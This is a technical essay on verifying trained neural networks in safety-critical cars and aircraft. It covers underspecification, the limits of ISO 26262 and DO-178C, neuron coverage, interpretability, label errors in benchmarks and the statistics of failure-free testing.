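| Speed (m/s) | Recorded distance (m) | Formula A (m) | Formula B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 9 | none | 33.75 | 18.75 |
| 12 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 15 | none | 63.75 | 78.75 |
| 18 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

Both formulas fit every recorded stop exactly, and more recordings at the same three speeds would not distinguish between them. At 9 metres per second they differ by 15 metres. Formula B is clearly wrong at that speed, because the aircraft travels 27 metres while the pilot is still reacting. Engineers know this from physics, not from the recordings, and they have no comparable formula for pedestrians in images.

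Training adjusts a network to agree with its examples, so Spanfelner and colleagues describe the result as correct "by construction" for those examples. Agreement with the training set therefore shows that the training algorithm worked, but it does not verify the network, because it doesn't show how the network behaves on other inputs.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers test on examples they kept out of training. This would expose formula B if some of those examples came from other speeds, but not if the test examples had the same gaps as the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on such a test. The model developers get then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers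 that set the network's initial parameters.

The paper first demonstrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.4 per day when β = 0.5 and D = 10, and also when β = 0.9 and D = 2. The two epidemics therefore look the same in early case counts, but about 48% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 12% at the peak of the second. Even correct equations and perfect early data do not determine the forecast.

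D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard neural network to classify images 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices. They also trained 30 versions of a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection. They tested all the networks on ordinary photographs and on heavily degraded copies. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

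| Test images | 50 smaller networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The falling averages reflect distribution shift, a difference between training inputs and later ones, which affects every network. The spread in brackets reflects underspecification. The smaller networks differ from one another over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on degraded ones. Underspecification is not the main reason these networks fail on pixelated images, because the spread is small compared with the 56-point drop. It matters because developers cannot use the ordinary test to pick the best of the 50 networks.

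The same thing happened with a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues produced ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical-imaging methods, assuming that changing the random seed shifts a score by about one percentage point. Under that assumption, a one-point lead is unreliable however large the test set, and a convincing lead must exceed three points. Their estimate of the seed's effect comes from data sets of a few hundred images, so it may be too high for larger ones.

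Others have looked for ways to choose between equally good models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest additional test that can decide between two candidates. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) examines what happens when developers add doctors' experience to prediction models for prostate cancer. Both approaches need information from outside the original data. D'Amour and colleagues found it encouraging that their results suggest further requirements need not reduce the ordinary test score. If many models are equally accurate, developers can choose one that also meets other conditions.

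### What developers can write down instead

A partial specification is one source of such conditions. Salay and Czarnecki define it as a constraint that every input and output must satisfy, though it may allow several outputs for the same input. One example is the height limit, which was 9 feet in the 2017 paper and 8 feet a year later. Another is an invariant, a change to the input that must not change the output. For instance, moving the whole picture one pixel to the right should not change a pedestrian's classification. Context can also supply constraints, since a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

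Unlike a training set, these rules cover an unlimited number of images. Developers can build them into training, check the finished network against them or use them in service to reject implausible detections. The height limit can stop a car from braking for a lamp post if the post's height is measured correctly. But a detector that never reported pedestrians would satisfy both the height limit and the invariant. Only sufficient conditions rule out missed pedestrians, and they have the grounding problem.

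Developers can also write requirements for the data. They might require images taken at night, in rain and from every region where the car will drive, then check whether the collection contains them. Deriving these requirements from the system's purpose is still difficult. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) cites recent surveys that call it an open challenge. The paper proposes starting from a diagram of causes and effects, and uses a detector of cooling faults in electric motors as its example.

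The labels need requirements of their own. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers state in advance how annotators should treat difficult cases, such as a pedestrian's reflection. It builds on a catalogue of 18 recurring errors, including wrong classes, badly drawn boxes around objects and disagreement between annotators. A good labelling guide comes close to a specification of "pedestrian", and it settles some cases that had no correct answer before. But it works only because annotators already know things it doesn't define, such as what a leg looks like.

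Practitioners sometimes sum up this approach as "data is the new specification", a slogan that Bensalem and colleagues quote. Formulas A and B show why it is false if taken literally. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) goes further and describes the model as behaving like a "learned specification derived from data". If the model were the specification, it could never be wrong, and there would be nothing to verify. The slogan makes better sense as advice to manage data as carefully as requirements. Doing so can prevent known omissions and labelling mistakes, but it cannot determine what the network will do with a new image.

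Requirements on the error rate allow some wrong answers but limit how many. Bensalem and colleagues, like Pai, measure this rate by how often inputs that the network gets wrong occur in use. Engineers can write such limits in formal language. In a case study of an aircraft perception system, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) requires the system to detect a runway incursion (something on the runway that should not be there) with a probability above 0.99.

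A limit like this rules out frequent failure but not any particular failure. Suppose small children make up 1.5% of the pedestrians a car meets, and its detector misses half of them and nobody else. Its overall miss rate is 0.75%, so it meets a requirement to detect 99% of pedestrians. Developers can set separate limits for children or for fog, and *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends tying every performance requirement to stated operating conditions. But such limits cover only the groups and conditions that somebody thought to list.

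*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human judgement in place of the missing rule. About 2,000 people looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Some images were intact, and others were degraded in one of eight ways, such as by blur, noise or artificial frost. For each type of degradation, the researchers estimated how much an image could change, on a scale from 0 to 1, before people's performance dropped significantly. The limit for frost was 0.84, so a classifier's accuracy must not fall on images with up to that much frost. The paper also requires that, up to a separate limit, the classifier's answers stay as consistent as they are after barely visible changes.

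None of 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, though the margins were often small. One widely used network scored 99.6% on the original images and 99.1% on frosted ones, which counts as a failure because the requirement allows no drop. In a toy example from Hu and colleagues, a classifier gets only a third of the original images right but passes because it also gets a third of the altered ones right. The requirement therefore excludes classifiers that degradation confuses more than it confuses people, but not classifiers that were poor to begin with. Its limits also apply only to one task and one kind of image. The frost limit of 0.61, for example, was for a set of low-resolution pictures. Degrading images also doesn't change what they show, so it can't turn a picture of a standing adult into one of a wheelchair user.

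### Is conventional software any better?

Conventional software often has inadequate requirements too. Spanfelner and colleagues discuss an airbag controller that treated acceleration above a threshold as a sign of a crash. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag went off and an accident followed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2009. Spanfelner and colleagues describe the specification as complete and found no sign that faulty code had caused the accident. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain assumption that only crashes cause such acceleration was false. Rushby likewise concludes that failures of flight software come from faulty requirements.

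The airbag's designers could have examined the assumption before anybody wrote code, by listing other causes of sharp acceleration and estimating how often each would occur. A network, by contrast, acquires its equivalent of the threshold during training, spread over millions of parameters. Spanfelner and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the effect of this in advance, even in theory. The difference is partly one of degree, since designers also tune an airbag's threshold to get good results. But that threshold is a single number with a physical meaning, so a reviewer can ask what else might exceed it.

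Verification also differs. An airbag that fires below its threshold violates its specification, and testers can check for violations at any acceleration they choose. A detector that misses a child in a new photograph violates the safety goal but may not violate any software requirement. Testers need a person to give the right answer for each image.

This also undermines the best available justification for aviation's methods, Rushby's idea that carefully developed software is possibly perfect. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that any learned model for a real-world task could be perfect, because failures are too easy to find. If they are right, the probability of imperfection in Rushby's inequality is 1, and confidence in the component depends entirely on showing that it rarely fails.

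## Why do code review, traceability and coverage say so little about a trained model?

Reviewers of the alarm read its four lines, trace each one to a requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. They can do the same with the program that runs a neural network, which is ordinary, usually short code that multiplies, adds, applies a simple threshold and repeats. But the network's answer depends on the numbers this program reads from memory, and these checks hardly cover those numbers.

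### The alarm as a network

Three neurons can replace the alarm's code exactly. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and turns any negative total into zero. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list this last step, the rectified linear unit, among the most popular choices for deep networks. The whole program is a loop:

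```
1  for each neuron, in order, do
2      total := bias;
3      for each input of the neuron do
4          total := total + weight * input;
5      end for;
6      if total < 0 then
7          total := 0;
8      end if;
9  end for;
```

The alarm sounds if the last neuron's total is above zero. These weights and biases reproduce the 5-metre rule:

| Neuron | Weighted inputs | Bias | Total at 6.0 m | Total at −6.0 m |
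|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 × distance | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | −1 × distance | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Alarm | 1 × Right + 1 × Left | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In a test at 6.0 metres, the Left neuron reaches −11, so line 7 runs for that neuron but not for the other two. This single test therefore executes every line and makes the decision in line 6 come out both true and false. Because that decision has only one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC, the strictest grade of coverage in aviation, whereas the programmed alarm needed three tests to achieve it.

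Suppose the Left neuron's weight is −0.1 instead of −1. The alarm then stays silent until the aircraft is 50 metres to the left, the same fault as typing −50.0 in the program. In the program, MC/DC required a test at −6.0 metres, which exposed the error. The same test would expose the fault in the network, because the changed weight turns the output at −6.0 metres from 1 to 0. But the test at 6.0 metres still passes and still gives 100% coverage, so nothing prompts the tester to try the left side.

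*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 real networks for tasks such as steering a car and recognising malicious files. For most of them, one randomly chosen input executed all of the code, and ten inputs were enough for every network.

In a conventional program, a special case usually has its own branch. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug that appears only when the input is one particular number. Random tests would almost never find it, but a coverage report would show that no test had run that branch. A neural network has no separate code for its special cases, so code coverage can't show which ones the tests missed.

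Code review and coverage testing of the loop can still reveal errors in the arithmetic, such as a missing bias or a loop that stops one neuron early, but not a bad weight. Those arithmetic errors would affect almost every output.

The decision in line 6 acts as a separate branch for each neuron. The network calculates a different formula for each combination of neurons above and below zero. Thirty-six neurons have up to 2³⁶ combinations, as many as the avionics expression with 36 conditions that would take 22 years to test fully. The taxiing network, with two million parameters, has far more.

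### What remains of ISO 26262

Salay and colleagues checked how much of the car safety standard still works for such components. They counted 75 software techniques, of which 34 cover individual units of software and the rest cover the architecture that connects them. Assuming that engineers use machine learning only for units, they sorted the 34 into those that apply directly, those that need adapting and those that do not apply.

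About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not apply. One is the rule against using the same variable name twice, because a network's weights have no names. A walk-through, in which colleagues step through the implementation together, needs adapting. Testing at boundary values applies directly because it treats the component as a closed box. Fault injection also applies directly, since engineers can break connections or change weights at random and observe the effect. Many of the most strongly recommended techniques apply directly too, but mostly at the lower safety levels.

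The 40% figure exaggerates the loss a little. Several of the standard's rules, such as limiting the use of pointers, guard against human mistakes that training cannot make. Salay and colleagues note that the standard favours languages such as C and would also cause difficulties for other well-established styles of programming. They suggest that it should state the purpose of each technique, such as making the implementation clearer, and accept other ways of achieving it. That would help with other programming languages, but for neural networks somebody still has to find a method that achieves the same purpose.

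A year later, Salay and Czarnecki measured how much depends on having a specification and how much on having a readable implementation. They gave a recommended method a weight of 1 and a highly recommended one a weight of 2, then calculated the share of the total weight that remains usable:

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Here *a* is the safety level, R(m, a) is the weight of method *m* at that level, and C(m) is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. Suppose a level highly recommends two methods and recommends a third, and only one of the highly recommended methods remains usable. The score is 2/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.4. Averaged over the four levels, the scores are:

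| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, testers often don't know what result to expect, and reviewers have nothing to compare the design with. A reviewer can still notice bad logic in a pedestrian detector if the code is readable, because everyone knows how to recognise pedestrians. Testers can run a component without understanding it, so an unreadable implementation barely affects testing, but it rules out most verification.

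A pedestrian detector built from a neural network has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation. The table has no row for that combination, but its scores still limit how much assurance can remain. At most 0.26 of the verification methods can remain. For testing, at most 0.03 of the weight depends on readability, so between 0.49 and 0.52 remains if the two losses add up. A fair estimate for the detector is therefore about half of the testing and at most about a quarter of the verification.

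These scores measure how much of the standard still applies, not how much safety remains. If the standard recommends two methods equally, they count the same, even if one finds hundreds of faults and the other finds none. Salay and Czarnecki also point out that the tests that remain usable pose a difficulty, because the standard treats every failed test as serious, at every safety level, and trained models normally fail some of their tests.

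Both studies assessed the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262. A second edition appeared in December 2018, so the exact percentages need a recount before anyone applies them to it. ISO has published separate guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

### Aviation's objectives, one by one

Dmitriev and colleagues examined the aircraft software standard, DO-178C, and found three problems with applying it to trained models. Developers cannot trace individual weights to the functions they serve. The standard's coverage measures are easy to satisfy but provide little information about the model, and here they cite the result of Pei and colleagues. Reviewers cannot determine by reading a model whether it is accurate and consistent.

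Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers can meet every objective for a network at Level D, where a failure would only slightly reduce safety margins. Their argument depends on DO-178C's distinction between high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for somebody to write the code without further information. They classify a trained network as low-level requirements because a programmer can turn it directly into code. They take the idea from an established practice in which engineers draw a design as an executable diagram and derive the code from that.

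Training then takes place before the software process begins, as part of designing the larger system. The high-level requirements are the written requirements that the developers had when they trained the network. Under this arrangement, the most relevant objectives are:

| Objective | Applies at Level D? | For a frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| Develop high-level requirements | yes | ordinary text |
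| Show that they are accurate and consistent | yes | ordinary review |
| Show that they are verifiable | no | – |
| Develop low-level requirements and trace them | no | the network takes their place, but nobody can trace it |
| Test the program against high-level requirements | yes | ordinary tests |
| Show that tests cover every high-level requirement | yes | ordinary review |
| Measure structural coverage | no | one input may be enough |

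The objectives that a network cannot meet in any useful way all belong to levels above D. Level D was designed for less critical software, so its rules leave out detailed design and code structure even for conventional programs. Developers could therefore seek approval for some networks under existing rules, though this wouldn't solve any of the three problems. Pai's No Entry sign detector might be a candidate, since the safety assessment rates the loss of its alert as minor.

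Dmitriev and colleagues' argument is weakest on the high-level requirements. They expect developers to test these in the usual way, which works for a requirement such as giving an answer within a tenth of a second. A requirement such as "Detect No Entry signs" is harder to test, because no set of photographs is enough to determine whether the network meets it. At Level D, nobody has to show that a requirement is verifiable.

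Above Level D, classifying the network as a set of low-level requirements means that developers have to show that those requirements are accurate, trace them and prove that the tests cover them. The supplement to DO-178C for executable designs allows simulation to replace some reviews, and Dmitriev and colleagues think that running the network on test data could count as simulation. That would help with most of the verification objectives but not with traceability or coverage.

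Treating the weights as a data file would not avoid the problem, because DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that such a file causes. They can do that for a small table of settings but not for millions of weights that nobody understands.

Developers can meet DO-178C's objectives for planning, quality assurance and version tracking at any software level, because these do not depend on how the software works. A well-documented project could therefore satisfy much of the standard without anyone knowing how its network will respond to a new image.

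### Tracing data instead of code

In conventional software, a trace can be just a comment above a function that gives the number of a requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argue in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that such a comment is valuable because it makes engineers think about why the function is there. Training a network changes only the values in memory, not the code, so comments in the code cannot justify what the network has learned.

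Aravantinos and Diehl doubt that anyone can write low-level requirements for the tasks that call for deep networks. They propose tracing what determines the network instead: the training data, the arrangement of its layers, and the "learning configuration", which includes the measure of error, the random seeds and the software versions.

Tracing data to requirements can easily become pointless. If a requirement concerns obstacles in towns, every image in the collection comes from a town, so they all trace to that one requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore suggest an intermediate document that divides the task into situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image then belongs to a situation, and a situation with no images reveals missing data.

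Tracing why each image is in the training set is a real gain, but it differs from tracing code because it doesn't show which behaviour the image produced. Deleting one condition from the alarm's code has a single, predictable effect, but deleting the roundabout images and retraining could change every weight. The new network might still handle roundabouts because it learned enough from other junctions, and it might get worse at something unrelated.

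In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Durand, Dubois and Moss argue for much less tracing for certification. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft. They advise developers to record data, settings and seeds to make experiments reproducible. For approval, however, they consider it enough to trace what is needed to rebuild the finished model, along with the test data that the developers never saw. Because the same training data can produce many different models, they would judge the model by its performance, as engineers judge hardware. Approval would then depend heavily on how much can be concluded from the test data.

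### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

For the three-neuron alarm with a threshold of zero, the test at 6.0 metres activates Right and Alarm but not Left, so neuron coverage is 67%. Reaching 100% requires a test on the left, which would expose the bad weight, so in this example neuron coverage does what MC/DC did for the program. On the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, single inputs that executed all the code mostly activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

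Pei and colleagues' tool altered images to activate more neurons while also making several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered correctly at a bend but turned towards the guardrail when the same picture was slightly darker. These results don't show that neuron coverage finds errors, because the tool also searched directly for disagreements. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone might not reveal many errors.

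Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which one input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. The choice of threshold may help explain why 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons in experiments cited by *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), while ten inputs activated at most 34% in the networks of Pei and colleagues. The 2019 paper also reports errors that remained after neuron coverage reached 100%.

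Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test set. Using eight networks, they generated 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images. They made the images with two standard methods for altering a picture slightly so that a network gets it wrong, adding a term that rewards activating more neurons. They compared neuron coverage with three qualities of the tests across 64 experimental results.

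| Quality of the tests | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Looking natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Producing a balanced range of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Part of this result is unsurprising, since a search that has to activate more neurons can put less effort into fooling the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation, not that the measure is useless. They also cite doubts about whether ordinary code coverage correlates with finding defects.

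Aviation uses coverage to find gaps in tests written from the requirements, not as a target for generating tests. Neuron coverage could still be useful for finding gaps even if it fails as a target. But a tester who finds a neuron that no test activates in a large network usually cannot tell what the neuron is for. It might respond to wheelchairs, to a quirk of the training data, or to nothing that occurs on a road.

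Researchers have proposed many refinements. Some divide each neuron's range of values into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others look for unusually high values, or adapt MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. *Surprise coverage* compares the network's internal values on each test with those on its training data, to check whether the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar inputs.

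Most of the evidence on these refinements is discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several of them with the number of faults that tests revealed, and concluded that they are not a reliable guide to that number. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that using them to decide which tests to run first was neither effective nor efficient. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

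Adding tests can lower a test set's score on NLC, a refinement of neuron coverage that had seemed to overcome the main objections. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) introduced the measure, which needs no threshold and takes account of how neurons vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the neuron's values. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show the problem in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with values of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5.

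NLC deals with this by leaving out any test that would lower the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks on two image collections, and the highest and lowest scores differed by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

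Kim and colleagues also criticise how researchers evaluate coverage measures. Most studies judge the measures on deliberately manipulated images, but developers also worry about mistakes in the training code and badly chosen settings. No comprehensive collection of real faults exists for comparing the measures, so Kim and colleagues created 101 faulty versions of a network by imitating common mistakes. The standard test images exposed 44 of them, while slightly altered images that had not changed the original network's answers exposed 46. Such experiments could eventually show that some coverage measure finds realistic faults, but so far none has the role that MC/DC has in aviation.

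Research on these measures has moved on to language models. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether they are practical at that scale. One of them compares every test with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tests. Ten thousand tests would need about a hundred million comparisons.

### Reading the network instead of the code

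Pei and colleagues explained neuron coverage by drawing a network that might mistake a clown for a car, with neurons labelled "Nose" and "Red". If real neurons came with such labels, a reviewer could ask sensible questions about them. Interpretability research tries to supply the labels by working out what a network's internal values represent.

Salay and Czarnecki wanted developers to use the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to check why each test passed or failed. A detector might find the pedestrians in its test images because the images with pedestrians happen to be darker than the others. Tools that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an answer can expose this. Salay and Czarnecki also distinguished explanations of what the model did from plausible reasons that a second model has learned to give, which may satisfy a customer but are no use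 as evidence.

One obstacle with neural networks is that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the usual hypothesis, called superposition, that networks use combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 0) for a leg, (0, 1) for a wheel and (0.7, 0.7) for a shadow. The first neuron responds to both legs and shadows, so neither "leg" nor "shadow" is the right label for it.

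A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It converts the original network's internal values, *x*, into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs *x* from that list. Training minimises the average of

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature values),

where λ sets how strongly to favour short explanations. In the example, the autoencoder can represent (0.7, 0.7) as one unit of "shadow", at a cost of 1, or as 0.7 of "leg" plus 0.7 of "wheel", at a cost of 1.4. It prefers "shadow". It would also do so if the picture really contained a faint leg beside a faint wheel, because the values are the same.

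Researchers have applied the method to image networks as well as language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires explanations that people can understand and experiments can test. Changing a feature must also change the network's behaviour as expected. If removing the "leg" feature stops a detector from finding pedestrians, that is much better evidence for the explanation than a convincing label.

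Autoencoders are themselves trained models, so a reviewer has to ask how far to trust them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that autoencoders can perform similarly without learning the same features. Two reviewers could therefore examine one network and get different lists of its concepts, whereas two reviewers of ordinary code would read the same source. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that features that seem to have one meaning may mix several, and that others duplicate each other. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* proposes a statistical test to limit the share of spurious features that researchers accept.

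Better autoencoders may reduce these problems, but code review also depends on the reviewer seeing all the code. A colleague who has read all four lines of the alarm's code knows that no other line mutes it at low speed. A list of features reconstructs the network's values only approximately, and the part it leaves out could include a rare but dangerous behaviour. Interpretability is therefore better at finding defects than at ruling them out. Finding that a pedestrian detector relies on the picture's average brightness is a good reason to reject it, but finding no such defect is only weak evidence that it is safe.

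Durand and colleagues go further and treat the network as a black box. They argue that there are too many designs, changing too quickly, for regulators to approve each one's inner workings, and that allowing only interpretable models would give up some of the safety that better models could bring. In their view, interpretability falls short of what software certification expects, but it can help engineers during development and investigators after an accident.

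## How much can testing show?

If reviewers treat a network as a black box, as Durand and colleagues recommend, nearly all the evidence about it has to come from running it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into an input, the program, its output, and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The oracle is usually the difficult part. Suppose a function that identifies leap years returns "false" for 1900. To check this answer, the tester has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

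Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) is the classic account of this oracle problem. People write many programs because they don't know the answer, so they cannot easily check the program's answer either. Perception components have a different version of the problem. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, but developers have no rule that would let a computer check the component's answers, so people have to do it. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need 300 hours to check the answers.

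### Where the right answers come from

Developers usually pay people to label a collection of images, then use the labels as the oracle. These labels contain mistakes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators search four widely used collections again for every visible object, with at least 11 people classifying each object. Experts then examined a sample of the images and counted the objects that the old and new labels had missed. The last column of the table shows clear omissions as a share of the objects originally labelled. It counts only omitted objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the annotators largely agreed on.

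| Collection | Missing from old labels | Missing from new labels | Clear omissions in old labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| KITTI (streets) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 2.4% |

KITTI's 41.5% overstates the problem because it includes objects in regions that the original annotators deliberately set aside. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports between 42 and 683 missing pedestrians in KITTI, depending on how small or doubtful a figure can be and still count. Penquitt and colleagues call missing objects the main source of label errors. Among large, unambiguous objects, however, they are the main source only in Cityscapes, while badly drawn boxes are more common in the other three datasets.

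Missing labels can hide a detector's worst failures. Suppose a test set has labels for 10,000 pedestrians and lacks them for another 240, which matches KITTI's rate of clear omissions. A detector that misses 50 of the labelled people has a measured miss rate of 0.5%. If it also misses all 240 unlabelled people, perhaps because they are hard to see, its true miss rate is 2.8%. If it finds them, those 240 correct detections count as false alarms. Penquitt and colleagues found that scores depend heavily on the quality of the labels, while the detectors' ranking mostly stays the same. Flawed labels are therefore good enough for choosing the better of two detectors, but not for showing that either meets a strict limit.

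Some kinds of testing do not need labels. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) names two main approaches. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, or no effect, such as shifting a picture by one pixel. Cross-referencing runs several models on the same input and treats disagreement as a sign of error, as Pei and colleagues did with driving networks. Both approaches find errors with little effort, but they can also miss them. Cross-referencing misses a mistake that all the models share, and a detector that never reports anybody always passes the one-pixel test because its answer never changes.

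A few tasks have an exact oracle. Testers can check the ACAS Xu networks against the table they imitate. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker, a program that calculates exact results, to grade a language model's answers about a mathematical model of decisions.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose testers have a reliable oracle and a component passes every test. Let *p* be its probability of failing on any one trial, and assume that *p* is constant and the trials are independent. The probability of passing *n* trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which follows from the formula that Butler and Finelli use for software failures. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

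(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true failure probability were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would finish without a failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence limit.

Pai's No Entry sign detector is allowed to miss at most 2 in 10,000 signs. If it misses none in n independent encounters, its developers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is at most about 3/n, so they need 3/0.0002 = 15,000 encounters to show that it meets the requirement. If it misses one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need about 24,000 encounters. Trained models normally fail some tests, so their developers will often need more trials than the 3/n formula gives.

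The same formula works for failures per hour if each hour counts as one trial. The rates below are those the FAA associates with minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
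| 10⁻⁷ per hour (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Testing alone can therefore cover minor failures, and major ones if the developers have a fleet. It cannot realistically cover the other two.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be about the future. If somebody with no prior opinion watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another *t* hours is

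t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a 1% chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Starting with a favourable opinion of the program helps only if that opinion is already very strong. An observer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably last a million must have believed roughly the same before the test.

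### A limit on all software

Both 1993 papers are about conventional software. The derivation of 3/n depends only on the number of trials and failures, so the limit is the same for the alarm's four lines of code and for a network with two million parameters. Testing cannot show a failure rate of one in a billion for either, so this limit is not what makes learning-enabled components unusual.

Repairing faults as they appear does not overcome the limit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures from the testing of a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, and the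 only way to become confident that it has not is another long run without failures. Retraining a network is a drastic repair because it can change every weight.

Building several versions of a program and letting them vote reduces the testing needed only if their failures can be assumed to be independent. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail together about three times in a trillion executions, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one execution a second. If they are not independent, the rate could be as high as one in a hundred per hour, and showing that it is lower takes as much testing as before. Butler and Finelli also discuss an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would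 predict.

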